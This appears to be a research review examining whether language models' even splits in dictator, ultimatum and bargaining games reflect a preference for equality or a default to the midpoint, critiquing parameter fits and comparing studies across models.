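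Each model played each game 100 times at a temperature of one, a setting that lets its answers vary from run to run. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek were "more efficiency-minded", meaning they leaned towards the larger total, and Llama 3 70B seemed more selfish. The paper notes that the original experiment was almost certainly in all four models' training data. Still, the result agrees with what Dodivers and Rafaï found for GPT-4o with a different method, and a default to the centre can't have produced it.

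The same model can show both a concern for the total and a default to the centre. In the ordinary dictator game every gift leaves the total at $100, so a dictator who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one gift to another and might well settle on half because it stands out. Once the experimenter multiplies the gift, the total depends on the choice, and the same dictator gives everything or nothing. The even split in the ordinary game would then reflect a default, and the gifts in the multiplied games would reflect a preference for a larger total rather than for equality.

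### From GPT-3.5 to newer models

Comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o is not enough to show that more capable models rely less on focal points. These are only two models, and they differ in their training data and in how OpenAI trained them to answer people, as well as in ability. Either of those training differences could have changed the gifts. Ability could also matter, because GPT-4o is better at arithmetic and a model has to register the multiplier before it can respond to it. Testing several models of different sizes from one family, with similar training, would help to isolate the effect of ability.

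GPT-4o dates from 2024, and no one seems to have published a repetition of the experiment with models released in 2026, though one could easily have escaped notice. *Sparks of Rationality* appeared in January 2026, but its dictator game used ordinary one-for-one gifts, so it can't separate the explanations any better than the game Brookins and DeBacker ran in 2023.

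## The Federal Reserve study of inequality aversion

Cook and colleagues, three of whom work in the Federal Reserve System, make the most detailed case that even splits reflect a preference for equality. They had ten open-weight models divide a pot of money and fitted a version of the Fehr–Schmidt formula to the answers. They concluded that nearly all the models they could fit dislike inequality more than people do. They never multiplied the gift, so the transfer that equalised payoffs was always half the pot, which was also the midpoint. Their other experiments, in which they changed the wording of the game or the models' internal states, are more useful for telling a preference from a default.

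The models date from 2024 and 2025 and range from Mistral v0.3, with 7 billion parameters, to Llama 4 Maverick, with about 400 billion. Cook and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude because outsiders can't download those models and rerun the experiments. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with models released in 2026.

### The two games and the offers

In the study's dictator game, Player A chooses *p*, the proportion of the pot to offer Player B, and keeps the whole pot if B refuses. In the "pie game", Player A divides the pot between two accounts and Player B picks one, much as one child cuts a cake and another chooses a slice. B will take the larger account, so even a selfish Player A should divide the pot evenly. Cook and colleagues used the pie game as a sanity check, and all eight models with reported results split the pot roughly in half. This is a sensible choice, but a midpoint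 agent would make it too.

The study used three wordings of the dictator game. One addressed the model and asked it to divide a pot "between us". Another described Players A and B and told the model that it was Player A. The third asked the model to advise Player A. The table shows the average proportion offered under each wording. These averages are calculated from the study's regressions for prompts that asked for no explanation, and they leave out the pot-size term.

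| Model | Adviser | "Between us" | Player A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Phi 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
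| OLMo 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

The last three models offered about half regardless of the wording. Most of the others offered about half as Player A but less, and sometimes almost nothing, as advisers.

### The fitted parameters

Cook and colleagues score each offer with a formula in which the pot equals 1. It uses the same terms as Fehr and Schmidt's but swaps the two Greek letters, so that alpha penalises being ahead and beta penalises being behind. With the letters swapped back to their usual meanings, the formula is:

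v(p) = (1 − p) − β · max(1 − 2p, 0) − α · max(2p − 1, 0)

A model doesn't always give the same answer, so Cook and colleagues add random noise, whose size is λ (lambda). They allow eleven possible offers, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the probability of each is proportional to exp(*v*/λ). The best offer is almost certain when λ is small, and all eleven are about equally likely when it is large. They then choose the values of α, β and λ that make the observed offers most probable.

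The study prints its estimates as logarithms. Converted to ordinary numbers, they are:

| Model | Being ahead (β) | Being behind (α) | Noise (λ) | Predicted chance of exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.29 | 59% |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 0.37 | 51% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 51% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.29 | 46% |
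| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.34 | 45% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.33 | 42% |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.31 | 42% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.38 | 10% |

The last column follows from the other three and doesn't appear in the study. Gemma 3 is missing because it always offered zero, which left no variation to fit.

Taken literally, these are extreme preferences. Every β except Maverick's is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt considered implausible. A value that high implies that a model would throw away its own money to reduce its lead, but Cook and colleagues didn't test this.

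### The human benchmark

For comparison with people, Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), *Meta-Analysis of Inequality Aversion Estimates*, which combined 85 estimates from 26 articles. The average human coefficient was 0.426 for having less than others and 0.290 for having more. In a revision later that year, *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, the averages rose to about 0.47 and 0.33.

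The comparison pairs one of these figures with the wrong coefficient. Cook and colleagues give the human values as natural logarithms, −0.86 for alpha and −0.71 for beta. The alpha value converts to 0.42, which is Nunnari and Pozzi's figure for aversion to being behind, but Cook and colleagues' alpha measures aversion to being ahead. The mismatch probably arose because the two papers use alpha and beta in opposite ways. The beta value converts to 0.49, which matches neither paper's headline averages.

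Correcting the mistake makes the models look more unusual. Mistral Small 3.1's β of 1.53 is 3.6 times the 0.42 that Cook and colleagues used, and 5.3 times the correct 0.29. The mistake therefore doesn't explain why the models seem so averse to inequality.

A more serious difference is how researchers obtained the human estimates. Only one of the studies in Nunnari and Pozzi's first version used a standard dictator game to estimate aversion to being ahead. Fifteen used small dictator games in which a more equal division changes the total payoff, so participants had to choose between equality and efficiency. *Social preferences or moral concerns* also takes its human estimates from a set of games with varied payoffs. Cook and colleagues used a single payoff structure, which is not enough to estimate three parameters.

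### Three parameters from two quantities

Let *d* be the gap between the two players' shares, so that *d* is 0 at an even split and 1 when one player gets everything. Compared with offering half, the formula changes the score in the following way:

- An offer below half scores lower by (β − ½) · d.
- An offer above half scores lower by (α + ½) · d.

The halves come from the dictator's own money. Moving away from an even split until the gap is *d* gains or costs the dictator *d*/2. Dividing by λ gives the two quantities that determine every probability in the game:

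A = (β − ½) / λ and B = (α + ½) / λ

*A* measures how quickly offers become rarer below half, and *B* measures how quickly they become rarer above it. The data are enough to estimate these two numbers but not α, β and λ separately, because a different λ predicts exactly the same offers if β is set to ½ + *A*λ and α to *B*λ − ½.

For Mistral Small 3.1, the study's estimates give an *A* of 3.51 and a *B* of 8.84. Every row of the next table fits the model's ordinary dictator offers equally well, and the middle row shows the published estimates.

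| λ | β | α | Offers of 0.1 for every 100 offers of 0.2 | The same, with gifts tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.29 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 50 | 17 |
| 1.00 | 4.01 | 8.34 | 50 | 22 |

A further restriction could determine which row is right, but the paper doesn't state one. It reports the estimates as logarithms, which implies that all three parameters are positive. For this model, that only means β is above 0.70. One sentence refers to α and β as the parameters that remain to be estimated, as if λ were already fixed, but the next passage describes estimating all three, and λ differs from model to model. The program may have applied an unstated restriction, or it may have started every search from the same place and stopped at the first of many equally good answers. The second possibility would also explain how the published standard errors could be small even though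 the data don't determine the parameters.

A second multiplier would solve the problem, as the last column of the table shows. Up to the equal-payoff transfer, each unit given changes the score by 2β − 1 in the ordinary game and by 4β − 1 when the experimenter triples the gifts. The ordinary data therefore give (2β − 1)/λ, and the tripled data give (4β − 1)/λ. Subtracting twice the first from the second leaves 1/λ, which can then be used to find β. This assumes that λ is the same in both games, which is a much weaker assumption than a specific value for λ.

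*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a broader approach to the same difficulty. It uses separate parameters for preferences and for the process that turns them into choices, and it uses three games instead of one.

### What the fit can establish

*A* is positive for every fitted model except Maverick, and it can be positive only if β is above 0.5, whatever the value of λ. So if the formula describes those models at all, the fit still shows that they are more averse to being ahead than people are on average (a β of 0.29). A β above 0.5 is less remarkable than a β of 2 or 3, since Fehr and Schmidt assigned a β of 0.6 to 40% of people when they matched the formula to earlier experiments.

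The estimates of α are much less reliable. For most of the models, almost any positive value would fit, because the dictator game reveals so little about how a player feels about being behind. Ultimatum games reveal more, because a responder who hates being behind will reject a low offer. Mistral Small 3.2's α of 1.75 implies that it would reject any offer below 39% of the pot, which anyone with a copy of the model could check.

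Two other studies give some reason to doubt that prediction. *LLM economicus?* (2024) fitted the same formula to ultimatum games, with 56 settings and 100 answers per setting, and found that language models were more averse than people to being ahead but less averse to being behind. In *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), a Gemma model accepted any positive offer. These were different models from Mistral Small 3.2, but neither result suggests that language models generally have high values of α.

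Gemma 3's offers of zero are also weaker evidence about its β than Cook and colleagues suggest. They infer that its inequality aversion is quite low, but any β below 0.5, including the human average of 0.29, leads to an offer of zero. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* put its Gemma model's β at about 0.54, just high enough to predict an even split in the dictator game. If that was the same version of Gemma, the β estimated in one game did not predict its offers in the other.

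### Why the preferences looked consistent

Cook and colleagues call the preferences consistent because the offers didn't depend on the size of the pot, but this doesn't distinguish a preference from a default. They also say that the Fehr–Schmidt formula explains the offers well because λ is quite small, but that reason is doubtful.

The size of the pot doesn't affect the share offered under the formula, by a midpoint agent, or by a purely selfish dictator, who always offers nothing. Finding that pot size has no effect therefore rules out some kinds of erratic behaviour, but it doesn't distinguish between these three explanations.

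Even the models' indifference to the size of the pot is hard to judge from the published numbers. The regressions appear to measure the change in *p* for each extra dollar in the pot, and the paper prints the coefficients to three decimal places. A coefficient of 0.0002 would appear as zero, but would change *p* by 0.1 if the pot grew by $500. Most of the coefficients were not statistically distinguishable from zero, though those for OLMo 2 and Llama 4 Scout were.

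Other models do react to changes of scale. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied all the payoffs in a game by a constant, which is like stating them in different units and should have no effect. But five commercial models changed how often they cooperated, and the size of the change depended strongly on the language of the prompt.

The noise parameter λ, at about 0.3, is not small when the whole pot is 1. The fitted formula predicts that Phi 4 will offer exactly half only 42% of the time, and that even Scout, the most regular of the models, will do so only 73% of the time. Even a small λ wouldn't prove much, because the data can't separate λ from the other parameters.

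A midpoint agent that sometimes misses the middle would produce very similar estimates. Suppose its errors are equally likely in either direction and become rarer with distance, so that *A* and *B* are both 5. It offers exactly half 46% of the time, as does the fitted version of Mistral Small 3.1. With λ at 0.3, the procedure assigns this agent a β of 2 and an α of 1. An economist would conclude that the agent was several times more averse to inequality than a typical person, even though its choices don't depend on the payoffs.

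The real models' errors weren't quite so symmetrical. Among the eight that the fit places near half, all but OLMo 2 erred low more often than high, as one would expect if they were somewhat inclined to keep money. But that inclination could skew the errors of a model that defaults to the centre as easily as those of a model that prefers equality.

When Cook and colleagues turn to their second task, a job-search problem in which a model accepts or rejects a series of wages, they acknowledge that with the Fehr–Schmidt formula "it was possible to rationalize essentially any observed behavior". The job-search theory was easier to contradict, because a rational worker should never accept a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit. The dictator game had no comparable rule for a model to break. Nearly all of the models accepted such a wage at least occasionally, and Mistral v0.3 accepted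 almost everything.

### Offers away from the middle

A pure midpoint habit can't explain the offers either. Every dictator prompt in the study's appendix ends with a request for a number between 0.0 and 1.0, so the midpoint was always 0.5. Gemma 3 answered 0 every time. In the pie game, where it again chose a proportion but Player B could take the larger account, it answered about 0.5. Its choice therefore changed with the rules, in the direction that self-interest requires.

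Gemma 3 may still have been repeating something it had learned. It explained one offer as a bet that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. That is the textbook argument for why a selfish player should make a tiny offer in the ultimatum game, not the dictator game. Phi 4 justified its 40% offer by what people commonly accept, which seems to come from the same literature's findings on how people actually behave. An answer away from the middle therefore isn't necessarily the result of weighing the payoffs.

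Mistral Small 3.1 is a clearer case, because it offered about 0.01 as an adviser and 0.44 as Player A, with the same permitted answers and payoffs. Cook and colleagues attribute the change to the model's role, but the adviser prompt also included a reminder that Player A wanted as many points as possible. The model may simply have acted on that reminder. If so, it could work out the selfish answer, and its 0.44 is unlikely to have come from misunderstanding the game. The adviser result doesn't explain why the model chose 0.44 when nobody had told it what to aim for.

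The three models that ignored the reminder, OLMo 2, Phi 4 and Mistral v0.3, look more like midpoint agents. They advised a player who wanted the most points to give away about half of the pot, when the correct advice was to give nothing. It seems more likely that they would answer "half" to any question about dividing a pot than that they put fairness ahead of the player they were advising.

### Describing the same payoffs differently

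In an experiment they call "prompt masking", Cook and colleagues presented the dictator game as a different situation with the same mathematical structure. In one version, the user has returned from Japan with yen worth, say, $500, and an acquaintance wants to buy them. The user can sell at a discount of *p*, or exchange the yen at full value if the acquaintance declines. Selling at a discount of 0.3 therefore transfers 30% of the money from the user to the acquaintance. Other versions involved a landlord who could reduce a tenant's rent and a currency trader who could sell a position cheaply to an institutional buyer.

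The next table compares three of these versions with the adviser wording of the original game, again for prompts that asked for no explanation.

| Wording | OLMo 2 | Phi 4 | Phi 4 Reasoning | Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game, adviser | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Selling yen to an acquaintance | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Advising a landlord on a rent cut | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
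| Tenant predicting a rent cut | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.12 |

Offers from both Llama 4 models fell to zero in the yen and currency-trader versions. The answer range was 0 to 1 in every version, so a model that always chose the middle would have stayed at 0.5.

A stable aversion to unequal payoffs should also have kept the offers near half, if the models treated the payoffs as equivalent. There may be good reasons to treat them differently. An institutional buyer isn't a person, and an acquaintance who can afford to buy yen already has money, so the discount is only part of what that person ends up with. Cook and colleagues also expected offers to fall as the other party became more distant, because people are less generous to strangers.

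But social distance doesn't explain the results very well. The discounts were not measurably larger when the buyer was the user's best friend instead of an acquaintance. Gemma 3 moved in the opposite direction from the other models, giving nothing in the original game and about 13% to a tenant.

Custom may explain more. Landlords sometimes cut rents by 5% or 15% but hardly ever by half, so a model that had learned the usual number for each situation would give answers like OLMo 2's and Gemma 3's. Half would likewise be the usual number for dividing a pot. The models' reasoning gives this some support, because Cook and colleagues found that masking seemed to work partly by steering the models away from published research on dictator and ultimatum games.

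Phi 4's results are harder to interpret. It advised the user to sell yen to an acquaintance at 53% off, which is bad advice under any custom, but its figure dropped to 16% for the landlord. It may default to half in unfamiliar situations.

Cook and colleagues found the masked wordings through a good deal of trial and error, so the results probably overstate how easily a change of story moves the offers. The tables also cover only five models, with 40 answers per model in each rent version and 80 in the yen version.

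### Personas and control vectors

Cook and colleagues also told the models to answer as fictional Americans. They used 60 personas from a dataset published by Nvidia and collected about 25,000 answers from each model. The choice of persona accounted for about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in the other six models they report.

Those models tended to change their reasons rather than their offers. When Mistral Small 3.1 played an accountant named Kathleen, it offered 45% and justified the offer with her professional values. A model with a firm preference for equality might well behave this way, but so might one that produced a number near half by habit and then wrote an explanation to fit. The result gives more reason to distrust the models' explanations than to accept either account of their offers.

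Control vectors change a model's answers by altering its internal state. To make one, Cook and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed by only a few words, such as "You are a rationally optimizing agent" and "You are a fair and equitable agent". They ran both prompts through the model, recorded the numbers each layer produced and subtracted one set from the other. The difference should represent the contrast between self-interest and fairness. Adding a multiple of this difference to the internal state while the model answers a new question pushes the answer towards one or the other.

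The researchers built the vectors from the currency-trader version and applied them to the ordinary dictator game. Pushing towards self-interest moved offers towards zero, and pushing towards fairness moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 began to offer close to half when the push was extreme. Since the vectors came from a currency-trading story, they had captured something more general than the wording of the dictator game.

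The study's best evidence that even splits have something to do with fairness is that changing how strongly the model represented fairness changed the offer. That would be odd if the model chose 0.5 only because it is the middle of the scale. But the experiment doesn't show that the same representation produces the offers when nobody intervenes, because a strong enough intervention can create behaviour the model wouldn't otherwise show.

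It also doesn't show which idea of fairness the vectors contain, because a push towards sharing the pot evenly and a push towards equal payoffs both lead to 0.5 unless the experimenter multiplies the gifts.

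## Stakes, wording and bargaining power

In the Federal Reserve study, a new role in the prompt was sometimes enough to change a model's offer. Other researchers have varied the amount of money, the unit, the opponent and the bargaining power of each side. An agent that always picks the midpoint would ignore all these changes. But a model whose offers change may be reacting to the wording rather than weighing the payoffs, so the direction of a change matters as much as its size.

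### Amounts, units and system prompts

Einwiller and colleagues tried eight amounts, eight units and eight system prompts in their dictator game. They changed one of these at a time and left the others at their defaults, which were an amount of 10, dollars as the unit and "You are a helpful assistant" as the system prompt. Some amounts had 10 or 20 decimal places. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 stayed closest to an even split, although the paper lists DeepSeek among the models that became more generous under one of the longer system prompts.

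Giving half of the endowment equalises the payoffs at any amount and in any unit, so this stability fits both explanations. But the experiment makes a default to the middle of a range less likely, because the paper's example prompt asks the dictator to distribute an amount without stating a lowest or highest answer. A habit of halving or a rule about sharing is a more natural explanation.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was much less stable. It tended to give away a larger share when the amount was larger, whereas people tend to give a smaller one. It also gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", though both name the same currency. A preference over outcomes can't explain that difference, because the outcomes are identical. A default to the centre can't explain it either, and neither explains why Gemini often gave away most of the money.

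Some of this variation could come from how the researchers measured the gifts. The models answered in free text, and each model then read its own answers and recorded how much it had kept. A model that misread its answers would look erratic even if its decisions were consistent.

The longer system prompts, which came from commercial chatbots, also changed the offers. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3 70B more generous, while Claude's had little effect on any model. The payoffs were the same in every case, so a model that splits evenly under one system prompt may not do so in a product that uses a different one. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with newer ones.

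### When the recipient can refuse

The ultimatum game adds a veto for the recipient to the dictator game but keeps the same sum and range of possible offers. A proposer who cares about money should therefore offer at least as much as they would give as a dictator. Polachek and colleagues compared the two games to test whether their ten models understood the difference. They set five stakes, from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and asked each model for 300 answers at each stake in each game.

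The next table shows the average share offered. These figures are simple averages across the five stakes, calculated from the paper's tables.

| Model | As dictator | As ultimatum proposer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
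| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Only the first five models offered more when the recipient could refuse. The other five offered less, even though a low offer was riskier in that game. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these five failed to distinguish between the games, but that isn't quite right, because a model that ignored the difference would have offered the same share in both. As a dictator, GPT-4 looked very much like a midpoint agent, giving between 48% and 50% at every stake, but as a proposer it offered between 17% and 32%.

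The wording of the prompts may explain the drop in the offer. Both prompts said that the smallest offer would earn the model the most money, but the ultimatum prompt also included a longer argument that a responder who wants money should accept anything above zero. GPT-4 may have followed this longer argument but not the short advice. The wording and the consequences both differed between the two games, so either could have caused the drop.

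A gap in the expected direction is easier to interpret. GPT-5.1 offered 11 points more when the recipient could refuse, which suggests that it took the risk of refusal into account. This is a self-interested response to payoffs, so part of GPT-5.1's 45% offer had nothing to do with fairness.

The absence of a gap would be harder to interpret, because a proposer whose β is above 0.5 would offer half in both games, just as a midpoint agent does. The comparison can reveal a strategic motive, but it can't distinguish a strong aversion to inequality from a default to the centre.

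Some strange jumps between stakes also don't show up in the averages. As a dictator, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave exactly 50% in all 300 answers at 20 rupees and again at 200 rupees. At 2,000 rupees it gave exactly 20% every time, and at 200,000 rupees it gave exactly 50% again. Testing it at a single stake would have suggested a fixed rule, but the rule depended on the stake. At 2,000 rupees it also offered 40% as a proposer, twice what it gave as a dictator, so at that stake it would have counted as one of the strategic models.

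GPT-5.1 followed a similar path as a dictator, giving 46% at 20 rupees, 13% at 2,000 and 47% at 200,000. A default to the centre doesn't predict this dip, and it is hard to think of a sensible preference that would. In the human experiment that Polachek and colleagues copied, ultimatum offers fell steadily from 24% to 12% as the stakes rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees.

Half of the prompts told the model that it had 493 rupees before the game began. An inequality-averse proposer who counted this money, and assumed that the recipient had none, should have offered more. Nine of the ten models offered less in the ultimatum game, and GPT-4's offers fell by about 15 percentage points. The models may have treated the recipient as equally well off, but a concern for total wealth would still not suggest lower offers.

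The versions of two models are uncertain. The paper's list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for the model it calls GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the one it calls Opus 4.1.

### Human and artificial opponents

Araujo and Uhlig had six models make ultimatum offers from pots of $10 to $10,000 and told each model whether the responder was a person or another AI model. One of the six, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, had a fitted offer of 50% at every stake when it played for itself against a person. Against another AI model, its fitted offer fell from 54% at $10 to 6% at $10,000.

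Tested only against human opponents, this model would have seemed to choose the midpoint by default. It abandoned the even split with AI opponents, so 50% was at most its default with people. The model may have predicted that people would reject unfair offers and that AI models would accept any amount. That would be a reasonable strategy, and it would make the even split a response to the payoffs. Or it may have learned to split evenly with people without predicting how they would respond.

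The models differed in which opponent they offered more money. The 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 offered another AI model about half of a $10 pot and a person only about 11%.

A model can also average near half without ever offering an even split. Llama 3.3 70B offered 44% on average, but its offers were around 90% when it played for itself and around 20% when it advised a person. Fear of refusal is a poor explanation for the 90% offers, because the model, when asked what it would accept as a responder, gave an average minimum of 10%. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful makes some of them too generous in negotiations.

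### Developers and generations

The widest comparison is Affonso's (2026) *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 38 games and 25 models from seven developers, including models from early 2026 such as Claude Opus 4.6. In ultimatum games, Anthropic's models offered between 40% and 50%, close to the human average of 40%, while OpenAI's newest models offered less.

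Affonso's games included the Nash demand game, in which two players each name the share they want. If the demands total no more than the pot, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing. Half is the obvious focal point, and an agent that defaults to the midpoint would demand it. Anthropic's models demanded only 32% to 41%, so two of them playing each other would leave at least 18% of the pot unclaimed.

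These low demands count against a default to half, but they are weaker evidence about a preference for equality, because two players who each demand 41% end up as equal as two who each demand 50%. The models may have been cautious, since a player who demands half gets nothing if the other demands 51%.

Affonso also found that behaviour changed greatly between model generations. In games such as the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 nano. Among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Cooperation is different from a concern for equality, and the models that cooperated more did not demand less in bargaining. Still, these changes suggest that results for GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0 Flash may not hold for their successors. The figures for the strongest models are rough, because each played only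 one trial of each game against each fixed strategy.

### A partial pull in bargaining

When one side in a negotiation is much stronger, theory predicts a very unequal division, so a pull towards the middle should be easy to see. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in such negotiations. The most capable were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max, all from 2025.

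A buyer and a seller negotiated how many units the buyer would purchase and how much it would pay. Only the buyer knew whether customer demand was high or low. The two took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The prompts told each agent to maximise its own payoff and didn't ask for a fair result.

Each agent's bargaining power came from its patience, set by a discount factor that shrank its profit with every round of delay. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 loses 10% of its profit per round, while one with a factor of 0.4 loses 60%. The less patient side has more to lose from another round, so it should settle for less. Liang and Xu calculated how rational players would divide the surplus, the combined profit from the deal. They then had each model negotiate with a copy of itself.

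| Buyer's discount factor | Seller's discount factor | Buyer's share in theory | Model buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13.1% | 40.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25.0% | 51.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91.4% | 70.9% |

The models responded to bargaining power, but much less than the theory predicts. Between the first row and the last, the buyer's theoretical share rises by 78.3 points and its actual share by 30.7 points, about 0.39 times as much. This ratio would be 0 for an agent that always divided the surplus evenly and 1 for one that followed the theory exactly.

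A simple formula describes the cases in between:

actual share = s · theoretical share + (1 − s) · c

Here *s* is the slope and *c* is the resting point, the share towards which the results are pulled. Putting the first row into the formula gives 40.2 = 0.39 × 13.1 + 0.61 × *c*, so *c* is about 58%. At that point, the formula gives the models' buyers the same share as theory does. The models' buyers got less than theory predicted when the predicted share was above that point, and more when it was below.

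This partial pull lies between a full default to the centre and full payoff sensitivity, and it could appear in the dictator game too. When the experimenter multiplies gifts by 4, the equal-payoff transfer from $100 is $20 and the midpoint is $50. A model with a preference for equal payoffs but a slope of 0.39 and a resting point of $50 would give about $38. An experimenter who expected either $20 or $50 might mistake that for noise or mild altruism.

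The estimate of 0.39 rests on only two conditions, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly. A line fitted to all four rows has a similar slope, 0.35, and again a resting point of about 58%, but it doesn't fit every row closely. The buyer's share was about 51% whether theory predicted 25% or 51%, so the models may have divided the surplus roughly evenly unless one side was very weak. Four averages are too few to distinguish such a threshold from a steady pull.

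The averages also describe individual negotiations poorly. Within each row, the buyer's share had a standard deviation of 30 to 37 percentage points, and patience accounted for only about 14% of the total variation. A slope of 0.39 could mean that most negotiations ended between the theoretical division and the resting point, or that some followed the theory while others ignored it. In the dictator example, a model that gave $20 in 39% of its answers and $50 in the rest would also average about $38.

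### Where the pull leads

A low slope shows only that bargaining power mattered less than it should have. Whether the models tended towards equality depends on the resting point, and the 58% figure looks less meaningful when the results are split by developer. Averaged over all four conditions, buyers got 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's, compared with a theoretical average of 45%.

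In the most extreme case, Qwen3-Max's buyers took 91% of the surplus on average, though theory predicted far less in three of the four conditions. Liang and Xu say that all nine models pulled the results towards a roughly even split, but that doesn't fit Qwen3-Max, whose sellers kept only 9%. The model may have responded too little to bargaining power without any tendency to divide things equally.

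The resting point also changed when the strongest models from different developers negotiated with one another. Buyers then got 46.1% when the theoretical prediction was 13.1%, and 80.6% when it was 91.4%. These figures give a resting point of about 72%, so the share towards which the results drift depends on which models are negotiating. The slope was 0.44, not very different from before, though this second estimate again comes from two conditions.

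The models may have ignored some of the difference in power because they couldn't work out what it implied. To reach the theoretical solution, each side must consider what would happen in later rounds and what the other side's offers reveal about demand. The weakest models struggled with simpler calculations, and 36% of GPT-4o mini's deals left one side with a loss. An agent that can't calculate what its position is worth might well fall back on a familiar division.

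Lack of effort is a less convincing explanation for the stronger models. When Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 reason more before answering, it reached agreement sooner, but the buyer's share did not change significantly. Persuasive language doesn't seem to be the main cause either. The differences between developers remained both when the agents could exchange only numbers and when the prompts no longer mentioned patience.

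Something like a pull towards the centre also appeared in a part of the negotiation that had little to do with fairness. The most profitable quantity was 80 units if demand was high and 40 if it was low. Sellers didn't know which level of demand they faced, and their opening offers averaged 60.5 units, close to the midpoint. A quantity of 60 suits neither kind of buyer, and in theory the seller should open with a different offer that gets the buyer to reveal its demand. The average could come from a mixture of offers near 40 and near 80, but Liang and Xu interpret it as the result of a rule of thumb based on expected demand.

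People show a similar pattern when they make inventory decisions. A shop that must order stock before it knows the demand has a most profitable quantity, which depends on its costs and prices. People tend to order an amount between that quantity and average demand, a bias known as "pull-to-centre". According to Liang and Xu, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues found the same bias in language models. That task has nobody to be fair to, so the partial pull in bargaining needn't come from a concern for fairness either.

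## Picking a number when nothing is at stake

If language models tended to choose central numbers in general, they would tend to give half when asked to divide money, for reasons unrelated to fairness. Researchers have tested for this tendency by asking models to pick a number. Models trained to follow instructions usually answer 3 when the range is 1 to 5, but they almost never answer 50 when it is 1 to 100. The rarity of 50 counts against a general tendency to choose it, but doesn't rule out a default to the centre when models divide money, because most of the prompts ask for a random number and 50 doesn't look random.

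### Calculating the answers instead of sampling them

Most studies of this kind ask a model the same question about a hundred times and count the answers, which gives only a rough estimate of each answer's probability when there are 100 possible answers. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated these probabilities directly.

A language model writes in tokens, which can be words, parts of words or digits, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Ansari's prompt asked for a random integer between 1 and N and nothing else, where N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The calculation has four steps, shown here with made-up numbers for a model that writes one digit per token:

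1. Multiply the probabilities of the number's tokens. If the model starts with "1" 60% of the time and then writes "7" 50% of the time, the result for 17 is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
2. Multiply by the probability that the model stops there. If that is 90%, the answer 17 has a probability of 0.27. Without this step, the figure for the answer 1 would include 17 and every other number that begins with 1.
3. Do the same for the number with a space in front of it, which many models treat as a different token, and add the two results.
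4. Add up the results for all the permitted numbers. The total is the chance that the model gives a valid number and nothing else. Dividing each number's result by this total gives the distribution of valid answers.

Ansari checked the calculation by sampling 5,000 answers from a small Qwen3 model. Both methods gave 15 as the top answer between 1 and 30, with a calculated share of 57.9% and a sampled share of 58.7%. Although the calculation leaves out unusual ways of splitting a number into tokens, and Ansari checked it on only one model, it avoids the sampling error in earlier studies.

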